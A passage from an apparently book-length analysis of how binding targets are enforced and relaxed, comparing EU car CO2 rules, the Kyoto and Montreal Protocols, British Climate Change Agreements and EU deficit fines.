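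A charge per gram makes this problem worse, because a gram cut only in laboratory tests saves the company the same 95 euros as a gram cut on the road. The EU introduced a more realistic test in 2017, but it has not closed the gap for plug-in hybrids, which can run on either a battery or fuel. Their official emissions are calculated on the assumption that drivers cover much of the distance on electricity. T&E, citing EU data, puts their real emissions at about six times the official figure.

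### How the binding targets were relaxed

In 2023 the EU tightened the law again. Companies had to cut the average emissions of new cars by 55 per cent and of new vans by 50 per cent by 2030, compared with 2021. From 2035, new cars and vans had to emit no CO2, which would in effect end sales of new petrol and diesel models. The European Parliament's *Fit for 55* records the vote as 340 to 279, with 21 abstentions.

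The EU first relaxed the law when a target was about to cost carmakers money. A stricter limit applied from January 2025. In May, Parliament voted 458 to 101 to let carmakers meet it on average over 2025 to 2027 instead of every year, according to ICCT's *European Parliament approves weakening of 2025 climate target for carmakers*. The official reason, according to the European Parliament's *CO2 emissions* (2025), was that the industry faced rapid technological change and growing competition. Peter Mock, who directs ICCT's European office, called the decision a setback.

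Suppose a company sells a million cars a year and is 6 grams over its limit in 2025, 2 grams over in 2026 and 8 grams under in 2027. It would have owed 760 million euros for the first two years under the old rule, but owes nothing under the new one. That seems sensible for a company whose electric models arrive a little late. But a company that stays 6 grams over for all three years will owe about 1.7 billion euros at once. It will have a strong reason to ask for another extension, and governments worried about jobs will find it harder to refuse.

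In December 2025 the Commission proposed to relax the later targets too, lowering the 2030 target for vans from 50 to 40 per cent and the 2035 target for cars from 100 to 90 per cent. Companies would have to offset the remaining 10 per cent with low-carbon steel made in the EU or with renewable fuels, according to the law firm CMS's *The EU Automotive Package* (2026).

Parliament's Environment Committee voted 48 to 30 on 4 November 2026 to scale the targets back further. It backed CO2 cuts of 35 per cent for vans in 2030 and 87.5 per cent for cars in 2035, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*. Steel credits could cover up to 7.5 of the remaining 12.5 percentage points, and companies wouldn't have to offset the other 5.

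The committee also wants to count a small electric car built in the EU as 1.4 cars when calculating a company's average emissions. If a company sells one such car and one petrol car that emits 120 grams, its average is 60 grams under the current rule. The committee's rule would lower that average to 50 grams without any change in either car's emissions.

As of early December, none of this is law. Parliament has provisionally scheduled its full vote for 14 December, and the member governments have yet to agree on their position, which needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65 per cent of the EU's population (*Verbrenner-Aus*, 2026). France and Germany agreed in October to support a 90 per cent cut with no duty to offset the rest. Ireland, which chairs the governments' talks, has drafted a compromise that would keep the 90 per cent figure and let companies use credits earned in 2029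 to cover excess emissions in 2030 and 2031 (Il Messaggero, *Auto Ue*). Until Parliament and the governments agree, the 100 per cent targets remain in force (Motor1, *EU Softens 2035 Combustion Engine Ban, Giving Carmakers More Breathing Room*, 2026).

### The argument over flexibility

Carmakers argue that the market has changed since 2023. Chinese companies often price their electric cars about 10 per cent below comparable European models, CMS reports, and some get state support. Electric cars make up only about a fifth of new sales in the EU, and a company can't force people to buy them. A charge would also take money from companies when they need it to develop new models. ACEA considers even the committee's changes for cars "too limited in scope and duration", according to Primary Ignition's *MEPs on Environment Committee vote 48 to 30* (2026).

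The critics reply that if European makers postpone their cheaper electric cars, the Chinese companies that already sell them will take the market. Newsbomb's *Ρήγμα στην ΕΕ για το 2035* reports that some governments share this fear. According to ClubAlfa, investors have committed almost 200 billion euros to electric cars, batteries and charging points in Europe. The Greens in Parliament say that moving the targets undermines the certainty such investment needs. T&E estimates that cars with combustion engines could still make up about 30 per cent of sales after 2035 under the committee's text.

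The carmakers have a fair point that demand depends on things they don't control, such as electricity prices and the number of charging points. But the critics are probably right that companies will learn from the changes that they can benefit from waiting. A company that built battery factories to meet the 2025 target paid for them on time, while one that waited got two more years. Companies planning for 2030 now have to weigh the cost of compliance against a fair chance that the target will move.

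They could also see the latest change coming. The EPP Group, the largest in Parliament, had pledged to reverse the 2035 rule and said the committee's vote fulfilled that pledge. The charge of 95 euros a gram is close to automatic once a company exceeds its limit, but the limit can change if it loses its majority, and the 2035 target passed by a margin of 61 votes.

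## The Kyoto and Montreal Protocols

A carmaker that exceeds its limit owes the EU a charge even if it thinks the limit is unfair. States have more freedom because no court or legislature can penalize them under a treaty they haven't accepted, and most treaties let members leave after giving notice. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, on greenhouse gases, both set dated targets under these conditions. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, but the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol before it took effect, and Canada left days before the first target period ended.

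### Kyoto's penalty for excess emissions

Kyoto gave each of about 38 industrialized countries an allowance of greenhouse gases for the five years from 2008 to 2012. A country that emitted less than its allowance could sell the rest, and one that emitted more could buy from others or pay for cuts abroad. Once experts had reviewed the final year's figures, countries had another 100 days to buy any allowances they still lacked.

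Under the compliance rules that the parties adopted in 2005, published by the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, a country that still exceeded its emissions allowance would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for each excess tonne. A country that had an allowance of 1,000 tonnes, emitted 1,100 and bought no extra allowances would therefore lose 130 tonnes. If its next allowance would also have been 1,000 tonnes, it would have only 870. The first 100 tonnes of the deduction make up for the excess, and the other 30 work like interest, at about 5.4 per cent a year over five years.

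The country would also have three months to submit a plan explaining why it had missed the target and how it would meet the next one, and would then report on its progress every year. It couldn't sell any of its allowance until it could show that it was on course to meet the next target, though this restriction would have little effect on a country that had nothing to sell.

An *enforcement branch* of ten people with legal experience decided whether a country was in breach. They served as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. A decision needed three-quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from industrialized countries and a majority of the other members. The procedure could take about eight months. A country could appeal against a finding of excess emissions only by claiming that it had been denied due process, and overturning the decision required the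 votes of three-quarters of the parties voting.

On paper, this arrangement was stronger than EPA's list of possible actions in the Chesapeake. It penalized a country for delay, and the enforcement branch had to apply the penalty once it had established that the country's emissions exceeded its limit.

### Why the penalty was weak

The country would rather take the penalty than buy the tonnes on time. If a tonne costs $10 in both periods, buying 100 tonnes on time costs $1,000 and giving up 130 tonnes later costs $1,300. But a government that discounts the future at the same rate as firm B in the lake example would count $1,300 due in five years as $768 today, which is less than the $1,000 it would spend by buying on time.

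A country that missed its target might not even bear the penalty later, because governments hadn't yet negotiated the allowances for the second period. A country that expected to lose 130 tonnes could hold out for an allowance of 1,130, which would leave it with 1,000 after the deduction. The others could refuse, but they needed its consent to any target.

The country could also carry its debt forward again. If it accepted a limit of 870 tonnes for the second period and emitted 1,000, it would be 130 over, and at the same rate it would lose 169 tonnes from its third-period allowance. But the 1.3 rate applied only to excess emissions from the first period, and the parties would have to agree on an amendment to set a rate for later periods.

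Even the legal force of the penalty was doubtful. The Kyoto Protocol required an amendment for any compliance procedure with binding consequences, but the parties adopted theirs by an ordinary decision. They promised to consider an amendment that Saudi Arabia had proposed, but never adopted one.

The enforcement branch never had to make the deduction. It did impose a lesser penalty, suspending several countries, including Greece, Bulgaria and Ukraine, from emissions trading because of faults in their emissions records. The countries fixed the faults, mostly within a year. Bulgaria and Ukraine had large surpluses to sell, so they had an immediate reason to comply. Repairing a record-keeping system is also much cheaper than cutting a country's emissions.

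### Canada leaves

Canada ratified Kyoto in 2002 and had to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but they rose. On 12 December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. According to China Daily (2011), it had to give notice by the end of that year to avoid the penalty. A withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice, so Canada left the protocol about two weeks before the first commitment period ended.

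Kyoto had no fines, although press reports said the decision saved Canada $14 billion in penalties. *Canada formally abandons Kyoto Protocol* (Curry and McCarthy, 2011) explains that Kent was referring to the cost of buying carbon credits abroad to make up the shortfall. In the compliance condition, the $14 billion was therefore the cost of meeting the milestone, not the loss for missing it.

The 1.3 rule probably had little to do with Canada's decision to withdraw. In the statement reprinted in Maclean's' *Canada out of Kyoto*, Kent pointed out that the government had said since 2006 that it wouldn't implement Kyoto. Bennett Jones' *Climate Change Developments* reports that Canada also refused a target for the second period, so the enforcement branch would have had no allowance to deduct from. Canada could have stayed in the treaty and missed its target without losing any tonnes, but leaving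 let it avoid a formal finding of non-compliance.

Kent blamed the previous government for accepting a target without a plan to meet it. According to IISD (2011), which reports on environmental negotiations, he also argued that Kyoto couldn't work without binding the United States and China, the two largest emitters. This complaint was reasonable, since the United States, Canada's main competitor and customer, had stayed out. A commentary in the Toronto Star, *Hitting Bottom* (2011), called the withdrawal Canada's lowest point in forty years of environmental diplomacy.

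The right to leave a treaty limits how much any penalty can achieve, because a state never has to lose more than its membership is worth. Suppose a state would lose 10 by complying and only 5, in goodwill, by leaving, while a breach would certainly bring a penalty of 40. The state will leave, and raising the penalty to 400 won't change that.

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that had targets and stayed in the protocol met them, though nine did so only by buying allowances or credits from abroad. Carbon Market Watch (2013), a campaign group, estimated that unused allowances came to more than 13 billion tonnes, with Russia holding 5.8 billion and Ukraine 2.6 billion. When governments set the targets, many countries in the former Soviet bloc were already emitting far less than their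 targets allowed. The group warned that if countries could use the whole surplus, those with second-period targets wouldn't need to make further cuts until well after 2020.

### Montreal's steps and how they tightened

CFCs are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam. The first milestone in the *Montreal Protocol* was to freeze each country's consumption of CFCs (production plus imports minus exports) at its 1986 level from mid-1989. Cuts of 20 and 50 per cent were to follow in the 1990s. The parties tightened this schedule twice before the 50 per cent cut was due.

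| Cut in CFCs from the 1986 level | Schedule of 1987 | Schedule of 1990 | Schedule of 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1993 | 1993 | – |
| 50% | 1998 | 1995 | – |
| 75% | – | – | 1994 |
| 85% | – | 1997 | – |
| 100% | – | 2000 | 1996 |

European carmakers' targets were loosened when they began to cost money. CFC targets instead got stricter, partly because evidence of ozone damage grew stronger and partly because chemical companies found substitutes sooner than expected. Each cut also showed that the next was affordable, which is one advantage of starting with small steps.

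The Montreal Protocol's voting rules helped its members tighten controls. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes how some treaties let a large majority of members change technical rules for everyone. Montreal's members can use such a vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers, without waiting for every parliament to ratify the change. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

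Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply. Under the later schedule, they had to freeze their use of CFCs in 1999, halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. In 1990 the parties created a fund, paid for by richer members, to cover the additional cost of switching to substitutes. Chayes and Chayes call Montreal the first treaty to provide significant money for this purpose. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined, which they both did.

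### Limits on trade with outsiders

Members of the Montreal Protocol also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, then stop selling CFCs to them, and later stop importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from those countries. A country outside the treaty could avoid these limits by showing that it was following the phase-out anyway.

The economist Scott Barrett considers these limits the main difference between the two protocols. According to a summary of his work by Harvard's Belfer Center, Kyoto gave countries little reason to join or comply. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. A treaty that punishes only its members' breaches gives them a reason to leave.

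Suppose that joining costs a country 4 more than it gains from its own cuts. It trades the restricted goods with 100 other countries, and its trade with each is worth 0.2. Members and non-members can't trade these goods with each other. If 50 of the others have joined, the country loses trade worth 10 whether or not it joins, so it stays out to save the 4. If 80 have joined, it loses trade worth 16 by staying out but only 4 by joining. The 12 it saves in trade is more than the net cost of joining, so it joins. The country is indifferent at 60 members and joins above that number, which makes membership more attractive to the next country.

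Getting to 60 is difficult because early members lose more trade than they keep. The Montreal Protocol therefore took effect only when at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* concludes that starting trade sanctions only after enough countries had signed dealt with both free riding and the fear of going first.

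South Korea plausibly joined because of the trade limits. It exported large numbers of refrigerators and other appliances, and it joined in 1992, a year before the ban on products containing CFCs took effect. But the trade limits and the fund were introduced at about the same time, and China and India had bargained hard over money. It's difficult to say how many developing countries would have joined because of the trade limits or the money alone.

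The threat was credible because it covered only a few products, which the members had already decided to give up. Members lost little by refusing refrigerators from outsiders, and doing so protected their own manufacturers from cheaper competitors. A similar threat for greenhouse gases would have to cover almost everything a country makes, from steel to clothing. Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) notes that when Kyoto covered only a third of the world's emissions, some lawyers argued that sanctions of any kind were highly undesirable. They presumably feared that punishing members harshly would deter other countries from joining.

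### From help to suspension

UNEP's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998) allows a member of the Montreal Protocol that suspects another of a breach to write to the treaty's secretariat with evidence. The secretariat has two weeks to send this to the accused state, which can reply. A state can also report itself if it has tried in good faith to comply and failed. A committee of ten member states seeks an amicable solution and makes recommendations to the full membership, which decides.

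UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* starts with help for a state in breach, such as money, training and technology. The next measure is a formal caution, and the last is suspending some of the state's rights under the treaty, including rights to trade and to receive funding. This resembles the pyramid of sanctions in *Responsive Regulation*, except that the members can combine the levels or skip one. They often offer a state help and warn it in the same decision that they may cut off its supply of CFCs.

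Russia was the first big test of compliance with the Montreal Protocol. In 1995 it told the other members that it would miss the January 1996 deadline for ending CFC production, and it asked for several more years. Its economy had collapsed, and its chemical plants had no money to convert. As an industrialized country, it couldn't use the protocol's fund for developing countries.

The members didn't grant a general extension. Over Russia's objections, they decided that it should give them better data and a detailed phase-out plan, and they restricted its CFC exports mostly to other former Soviet states. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, provided money that depended partly on whether the committee was satisfied with Russia's progress. Several governments later helped pay to close the plants, and Russia ended production in December 2000, almost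 five years late.

In the meantime, smugglers sold a lot of illegal CFCs, some of them Russian, in western countries. But the members had avoided EPA's mistake with Pennsylvania, which was to release all the withheld money in return for a new strategy. Russia had to keep showing progress to get its money, and it had few other buyers for its CFCs. Russia received the help and faced the pressure at the same time, so the case doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough.

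The second test was a breach that no state had reported. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues announced in *Nature* that atmospheric levels of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although members had reported almost no production. Somebody was making the gas illegally, probably in eastern Asia. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase, perhaps more, to eastern China.

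Chinese foam manufacturers told the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China inspected factories, shut down illegal producers and promised better monitoring. By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. The protocol's other members asked for information and discussed how to improve monitoring, but didn't formally declare China in breach.

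Scientists could detect the gas in the air, so China couldn't rely on its own reports alone. But several years passed before anyone could be sure of the rise, and the monitoring stations covered some regions much better than others. The episode also shows that cheap substitutes don't remove every reason to cheat, because a small saving was enough to tempt some foam manufacturers.

### Do states break promises because they can't keep them?

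Much of this fits Chayes and Chayes's argument that states generally mean to keep their treaties and that most breaches have innocent causes. The text may be ambiguous, the state may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or the changes it promised may take longer than expected. Political scientists call this the *managerial* view, because its proponents see a breach as a problem for the parties to manage together. They recommend clearer rules, technical help and openness about what each party is doing, with sanctions only for flagrant cases.

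Chayes and Chayes's best evidence from Montreal concerns reporting. Four years after governments signed the treaty, only about half of its members had fully reported their CFC consumption. The members set up a group of experts, which found that most of the states that hadn't reported were developing countries that lacked the expertise to do so. Punishing them wouldn't have produced the figures. Chayes and Chayes also point out that a treaty may bind a state, but drivers, farmers and factory owners have to change what they do. A government can pass the right law and still fail to control them, as China's experience later showed.

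They say nobody could measure how often states comply, but that a general willingness to comply is a useful assumption for people who design treaties. They support this assumption by arguing that governments shape treaties to fit their interests, that officials follow established rules by habit, and that states feel bound by what they sign.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They accept that compliance is high but think it is little evidence about enforcement, because states mostly sign treaties that require only small changes. They compare relying on compliance rates to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes. An orchestra that has stopped rehearsing can still make few mistakes if it plays only easy pieces.

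Their *enforcement* view is that deeper commitments need stronger punishments. In one of their examples, two countries have tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them. If either cheats, the other raises its tariffs again. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if the punishment lasts two periods. No treaty can hold with a cut larger than about 37 per cent, even if the punishment lasts forever, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation.

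Both sides discuss the same treaty on oil pollution from ships. From 1954 governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and captains widely ignored the limits. In 1978 the governments required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and almost all shipowners complied. Chayes and Chayes emphasize that an inspector can easily see a tank but can't watch every ship at sea. Downs and colleagues emphasize that a port could now detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost to its operator of some $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since requiring equipment instead of limiting measured discharges made breaches easier to prove, and the new rules also allowed much heavier penalties than the old ones.

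Canada is a harder case for the managerial view because its target was clear, it was a rich country with capable officials, and it had ten years between signing the treaty and the start of the target period. Chayes and Chayes note that a lawful withdrawal isn't a breach, though it may weaken the treaty. Kyoto therefore still has a record of full compliance despite Canada's withdrawal, and this mainly shows that such a record can mean little. The huge surplus of emission allowances in Russia and Ukraine also supports the claim that states comply because they have promised little.

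But the enforcement view doesn't explain Japan very well. Japan paid for many credits to meet its Kyoto target, even though it was about to refuse a second target and so had little to fear from the 1.3 rule. It may have cared about its reputation, especially for a treaty named after one of its cities, or felt bound by its promise. Some states evidently keep expensive commitments without much of a penalty, though Japan's refusal of a second target suggests this willingness has limits.

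The two views also conflict less in practice than in theory. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. Chayes and Chayes accept sanctions for flagrant breaches. Montreal's members used both approaches at once with Russia, which was probably sensible given that they couldn't tell exactly how much of Russia's delay was unavoidable.

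### What the two treaties can show

Sandler (2017), in *Environmental cooperation*, contrasts Montreal's effectiveness with Kyoto's ineffectiveness, although both dealt with harms that affect every country. The treaties differed in much more than enforcement, so this contrast alone does not establish that Montreal's trade limits and Kyoto's weak penalty explain the difference in outcomes.

The biggest difference between the protocols was cost. A small number of companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from selling the substitutes. In 1988 EPA estimated that Montreal would cost the United States about $20 billion and bring it more than $3 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths. The United States would have gained from phasing out CFCs even if no other country had done so. Cutting greenhouse gases meant changing power stations, vehicles,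 heating and much of heavy industry, and most of the benefit of one country's cuts would go to people in other countries.

Downs and colleagues therefore count Montreal among the easy treaties. They note that most early cuts in CFC emissions came before the treaty was ratified, and cite an earlier article in which Barrett doubted that the treaty had achieved much more than countries would have done alone. His later praise for the trade limits doesn't necessarily contradict this. The early cuts were mostly in rich countries that had good reasons to make them anyway. The trade limits mattered more for countries that were still building refrigerator factories and might otherwise have taken over the trade in CFCs.

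Comparing the two treaties can't separate the effect of cheap substitutes from the effect of enforcement, since Montreal had both and Kyoto had neither. Nobody knows whether Canada would have stayed in Kyoto if it had included trade limits, or whether South Korea would have joined Montreal without them. The weakness of Kyoto's 1.3 rule is easier to establish because it follows from the rule itself. The penalty is deducted from an allowance that a state can renegotiate or refuse, so it isn't much of a loss, whether the cuts are cheap or expensive.

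Montreal's success at tightening its limits may also owe more to falling costs than to the treaty. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (2021) reports that Barrett still sees lessons in Montreal for climate negotiators. He recommends separate agreements for particular gases and industries, where a narrow trade measure might be credible. Montreal's members tried something similar in 2016, when they agreed to phase down HFCs, which had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators but are powerful greenhouse gases. The United States, which never ratified Kyoto, ratified the HFC agreement in 2022, when American companies already had substitutes to sell.

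## British climate agreements and EU budget rules

When Russia missed its deadline under the Montreal Protocol, the other members decided how to respond. EU finance ministers do the same when one of their own governments runs too large a deficit, and between the launch of the euro in 1999 and the end of 2025 they never fined a government for it. In Britain, the regulator must bill any firm that misses an energy target, and most firms pay on time.

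### A tax discount with conditions

Since April 2001 British businesses have paid a tax on energy, the Climate Change Levy. Firms in energy-intensive industries can avoid most of it by signing a *Climate Change Agreement*, which sets them targets for energy efficiency or carbon emissions. The UK government's *Government response to Climate Change Agreements* (2024) estimates that the discount costs taxpayers about £310 million a year.

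The current phase began in January 2026. The UK government's *Climate Change Agreements* (2026), its guidance to the regulator, sets out three target periods: 2026, 2027–2028 and 2029–2030. Ministers negotiate a target for each industry with its trade association, and each facility then gets its own. A facility that meets its target keeps the discount for the next *certification period*, which usually lasts two years. The last certification period runs from July 2031 to March 2033, so a firm that misses the final target could still lose 21 months of discount.

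A firm that misses can pay a *buy-out fee* for each excess tonne of carbon dioxide, or lose the discount. The Environment Agency's *Underlying Climate Change Agreement*, the regulator's model text, leaves it little room for mercy. The Agency must send the firm a fee notice, and it must not certify a facility that has neither met its target nor paid. The fee is

A × (W − S)

where A is the price per tonne, W the number of tonnes above the target, and S any surplus the facility has saved up from earlier periods of the current phase. For 2026, S is zero.

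The price was £25 a tonne for 2024. The government now derives it from the levy's rates, and the law firm Ashfords gives the new figure as £37 in *Important changes to the climate change agreements scheme*. At that price, a firm pays roughly the full tax on its excess emissions and keeps the discount on the rest.

A plant that exceeds its 2026 target by 1,257 tonnes, the average miss in 2024, would report this by 1 May 2027 and owe £46,509 (1,257 × £37) by 1 July. If it uses 20 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and 30 million of gas a year, the full levy would be about £400,000, based on the April 2026 rate of 0.801 pence per kilowatt-hour in Energy Advice Hub's *A quick guide to Climate Change Agreements*. The discounts for the current certification period are 92 per cent on electricity and 89 per cent on gas. If these rates last, the plant saves about £361,000 a year, or £722,000 by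 June 2029. It would have to exceed its target by about 19,500 tonnes before leaving the scheme became cheaper than paying for the excess, and a plant of this size probably emits much less than that in a year.

The firm therefore pays because refusing would cost it far more, and the Agency doesn't have to pursue it for the money. As in the Danish energy scheme, the tax already exists, so no new law is needed. If a corrected report later shows that a firm owed more and the firm doesn't pay, the Agency must withdraw the discount for the periods affected, and the tax authority may reclaim the money.

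The Agency has more discretion over paperwork. According to the Environment Agency's *Climate change agreements* (2025), it warned 50 firms of a penalty for reporting late on 2024. After the previous round, it waived the penalty for five first-time offenders who reported within ten working days, and it recorded one penalty of £1,668.08. A firm can appeal to a tribunal against a fee notice or the loss of its discount, and the appeal suspends the decision until the tribunal rules.

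### Most firms now miss

Just over half of the agreements met their targets in 2017–18, according to the Environment Agency's *Climate Change Agreements* report for that period. A UK government press release (2021) and the Environment Agency's *Climate change agreements* report on 2021–22 show that the share has since fallen below half.

| Target period | Agreements that met their target | Fee per tonne | Fees received by the deadline |
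|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 52.4% | £14 | £28.9 million |
| 2019–20 | 47.4% | £14 | £33.1 million |
| 2021–22 | 46.5% | £18 | £44.9 million |
| 2024 | 45.5% | £25 | £40.2 million |

In 2025 the Agency sent 1,787 fee notices, and 1,502 of the firms paid by the deadline. Firms have paid about £191 million over the six target periods since 2013. Many evidently choose to pay the fee instead of cutting emissions, which is reasonable if cutting a tonne would cost them £60 and the fee is £25 a tonne.

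The group did much better than these shares suggest. In 2024 firms emitted 5.9 million tonnes less than they would have at their 2018 efficiency, while meeting every target exactly would have saved only 2.5 million. A minority of firms beat their targets by a very wide margin, and a single agreement accounted for 12 per cent of the total surplus. If the firms had shared one collective target, they would have met it easily and nobody would have paid anything. The Environment Agency doesn't estimate how much of the saving the agreements caused.

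### Did the first agreements save any energy?

The first agreements, from 2001, gave firms an 80 per cent discount, and nearly all of them kept it. Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014), in *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing*, report that 88 per cent of agreements complied in the first target period, 98 per cent in the second and 99 per cent in the third. The trade publication edie reported that only 23 facilities lost their discount for missing a target in one early round. The consultancy AEA found in *Climate Change Agreements* that compliance in the fifth period was still above 99 per cent among the facilities that reported, although only 38 of 54 industries had met their targets outright.

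One reason was that a firm could miss its own target and still keep the discount if its industry met the collective one. In 2004, about 250 agreements kept the discount only because of this rule. A firm could also comply by buying emission allowances, which cost between £7 and £15 per ton of carbon for most of the period, while the full levy was equivalent to £16 to £31 per ton, depending on the fuel.

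The targets were also easy. On average they required firms to improve their energy efficiency by 11 per cent between 2000 and 2010. The government expected an improvement of only 4.8 per cent without the agreements, but other official forecasts put it at 9.5 per cent, or 11.5 per cent once they included the levy's effect. More than two-thirds of industries chose a starting year before 2000, some as early as 1990, and so counted savings they had already made. Firms could also have a target adjusted afterwards if their output fell or their products changed. By 2002 firms reported savings of 4.5 million tons of carbon a year, against a target of 2.5 million for 2010, though more than half of the savings came from a slump in steel production.

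Martin and colleagues tested the agreements by comparing plants that had them with plants that paid the full levy. The levy added about 15 per cent to a typical firm's energy bill, but only about 3 per cent for a plant with an agreement. A simple comparison would be misleading because firms chose whether to join. Those that joined were larger and used more energy, and firms that already expected their energy use to fall had the most to gain from signing.

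The researchers got around this by using a quirk in the eligibility rules. Only plants whose activities fell under an older pollution law could join. A factory making glass containers qualified but a plant recycling them didn't, although both use a lot of energy. Whether a plant qualified therefore had little to do with how its energy use was about to change, and eligible and ineligible plants followed similar trends before 2001.

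After the tax began, electricity use at plants outside the pollution register fell by about 7 per cent relative to plants on it. Being on the register changed the tax rate for only about a third of plants, so the effect on those plants was roughly three times as large. The full tax cut electricity use by an estimated 22.6 per cent more than an agreement did, and cut energy spending as a share of output by about 18 per cent. The researchers found no significant effect on jobs, output or plant closures, which undermines the main reason for giving the discount.

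The electricity estimate, based on 1,079 plants, is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a cut of more than a third. The effect on total carbon emissions was smaller, at 8.4 per cent, and not statistically significant, possibly because some plants switched to other fuels. The comparison can't show that the agreements achieved nothing, since both groups may have saved more than they would have with no policy.

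Paul Ekins and Ben Etheridge had earlier concluded that the package saved more carbon than a tax without discounts would have. They thought signing an agreement made managers measure their energy use and notice cheap ways to reduce it. That may well have happened in some firms, but their conclusion depends on the government's pessimistic forecast of what firms would have done anyway. Martin and colleagues didn't need such a forecast, so their evidence is stronger, at least for the three years they studied.

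Firms still bargain over targets. For the 2024 period, the government first proposed a 40.9 per cent improvement for horticulture and 12 per cent for poultry. After the farmers' union NFU and its energy arm objected, the government lowered the targets to 13 and 10 per cent. The union says the original targets didn't reflect how efficient its members' businesses were. Its objection may be fair, since a target that no greenhouse can meet only raises the industry's taxes. But an industry that is certain to pay for every tonne over its target also has an obvious reason to argue for a weaker one.

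### Ministers who judge one another

In the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, European governments agreed to keep their yearly deficits to 3 per cent of GDP. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added deadlines and fines, largely because Germany insisted on them. The Commission monitors budgets and recommends each step, but the Council, made up of national ministers, decides.

In an *excessive deficit procedure*, the Council finds that a country's deficit is too large and sets a deadline for correcting it. If the government does too little, the Council can issue a formal notice. If that fails and the country uses the euro, the Council can impose sanctions. Under the 1997 rules, the sanction started as a deposit and became a fine after two years.

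A minister who votes to punish another country this year may need that country's vote next year. A fine also increases the deficit it is meant to discourage.

In November 2003 France and Germany both had deficits above 3 per cent of GDP for the second year running, and the Commission recommended formal notices, the last step before sanctions. Neither government could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. The recommendations didn't get enough votes. Ministers instead suspended both procedures and accepted promises to bring the deficits below 3 per cent by 2005, over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain.

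The Commission took the Council to the EU's Court of Justice, which in July 2004 annulled the suspension because ministers hadn't followed the required procedure. But the court didn't order them to vote for the notices. In 2005 governments rewrote the pact to allow longer deadlines and more grounds for delay. Germany's deficit was still above 3 per cent that year.

### The fines of zero

After the euro debt crisis began, the EU tried to take the decision to fine a country away from ministers. Under a 2011 regulation, a euro country that fails to act on its deficit faces a fine of 0.2 per cent of GDP. The Commission recommends the fine, which takes effect unless a weighted majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. A government therefore needs a majority on its side to escape the fine, whereas before it needed only enough votes to block a majority in favour of the fine.

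Spain and Portugal were the first real test. In 2015 Spain's deficit was 5.1 per cent of GDP, against a target of 4.2, and Portugal's was 4.4 per cent, though it was supposed to fall below 3 that year. In July 2016 ministers found that neither government had taken effective action, which allowed fines of about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal.

But the regulation also let the Commission recommend a smaller fine, or none, if the government asked and gave good reasons. Both governments asked, citing their reforms and the hardship of the crisis, and the Commission recommended no fine. Under the new voting rule, ministers needed a majority to overturn a recommendation, whether it was to impose a fine or waive it, and the waiver passed.

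The 2011 reform moved much of the discretion from the ministers to the Commission but did not remove it. The Commission was no keener than the ministers to punish governments, whose cooperation it needs for nearly all its other work. A few weeks before the decision on Spain and Portugal, its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, explained its leniency towards France by saying "because it is France".

### Smaller fines since 2024

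A 2024 reform set fines of up to 0.05 per cent of GDP, payable every six months until the government takes effective action. For an economy of €1 trillion, each payment is at most €500 million, so it takes at least four to reach the €2 billion due at once under the 2011 rule. The smaller amounts follow the same reasoning as the pyramid of sanctions.

In July 2024 the Council opened excessive deficit procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy. By the end of 2025 it had never fined a government for an excessive deficit.

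The EU has used other penalties. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018 because regional authorities had misreported their finances. In March 2012 it suspended €495 million of development funds for Hungary, which doesn't use the euro and so can't be fined for its deficit. The suspension was due to take effect in January 2013, but ministers lifted it in June 2012 after Hungary's government promised further budget measures. Ministers can evidently act when the breach is clear and the penalty small, or when they can withhold money instead of demanding it. Hungary also had less influence than France or Germany, which may have made it easier to penalize.

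### Where the pressure goes

British firms know they will have to pay if they miss a target, so they argue beforehand about the target, the starting year and the price per tonne. European governments can leave a strict 3 per cent deficit limit in the treaty for decades and argue about each breach when it happens, because they know a fine is unlikely. Carmakers subject to the car emissions law acted like the British firms and concentrated on getting the limit changed.

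Both patterns have exceptions. European governments also loosened their targets in 2005 and again in 2024, when the EU gave each country its own spending path over four to seven years. More than half of the British agreements now miss their targets, so those targets can't be trivial for everyone.

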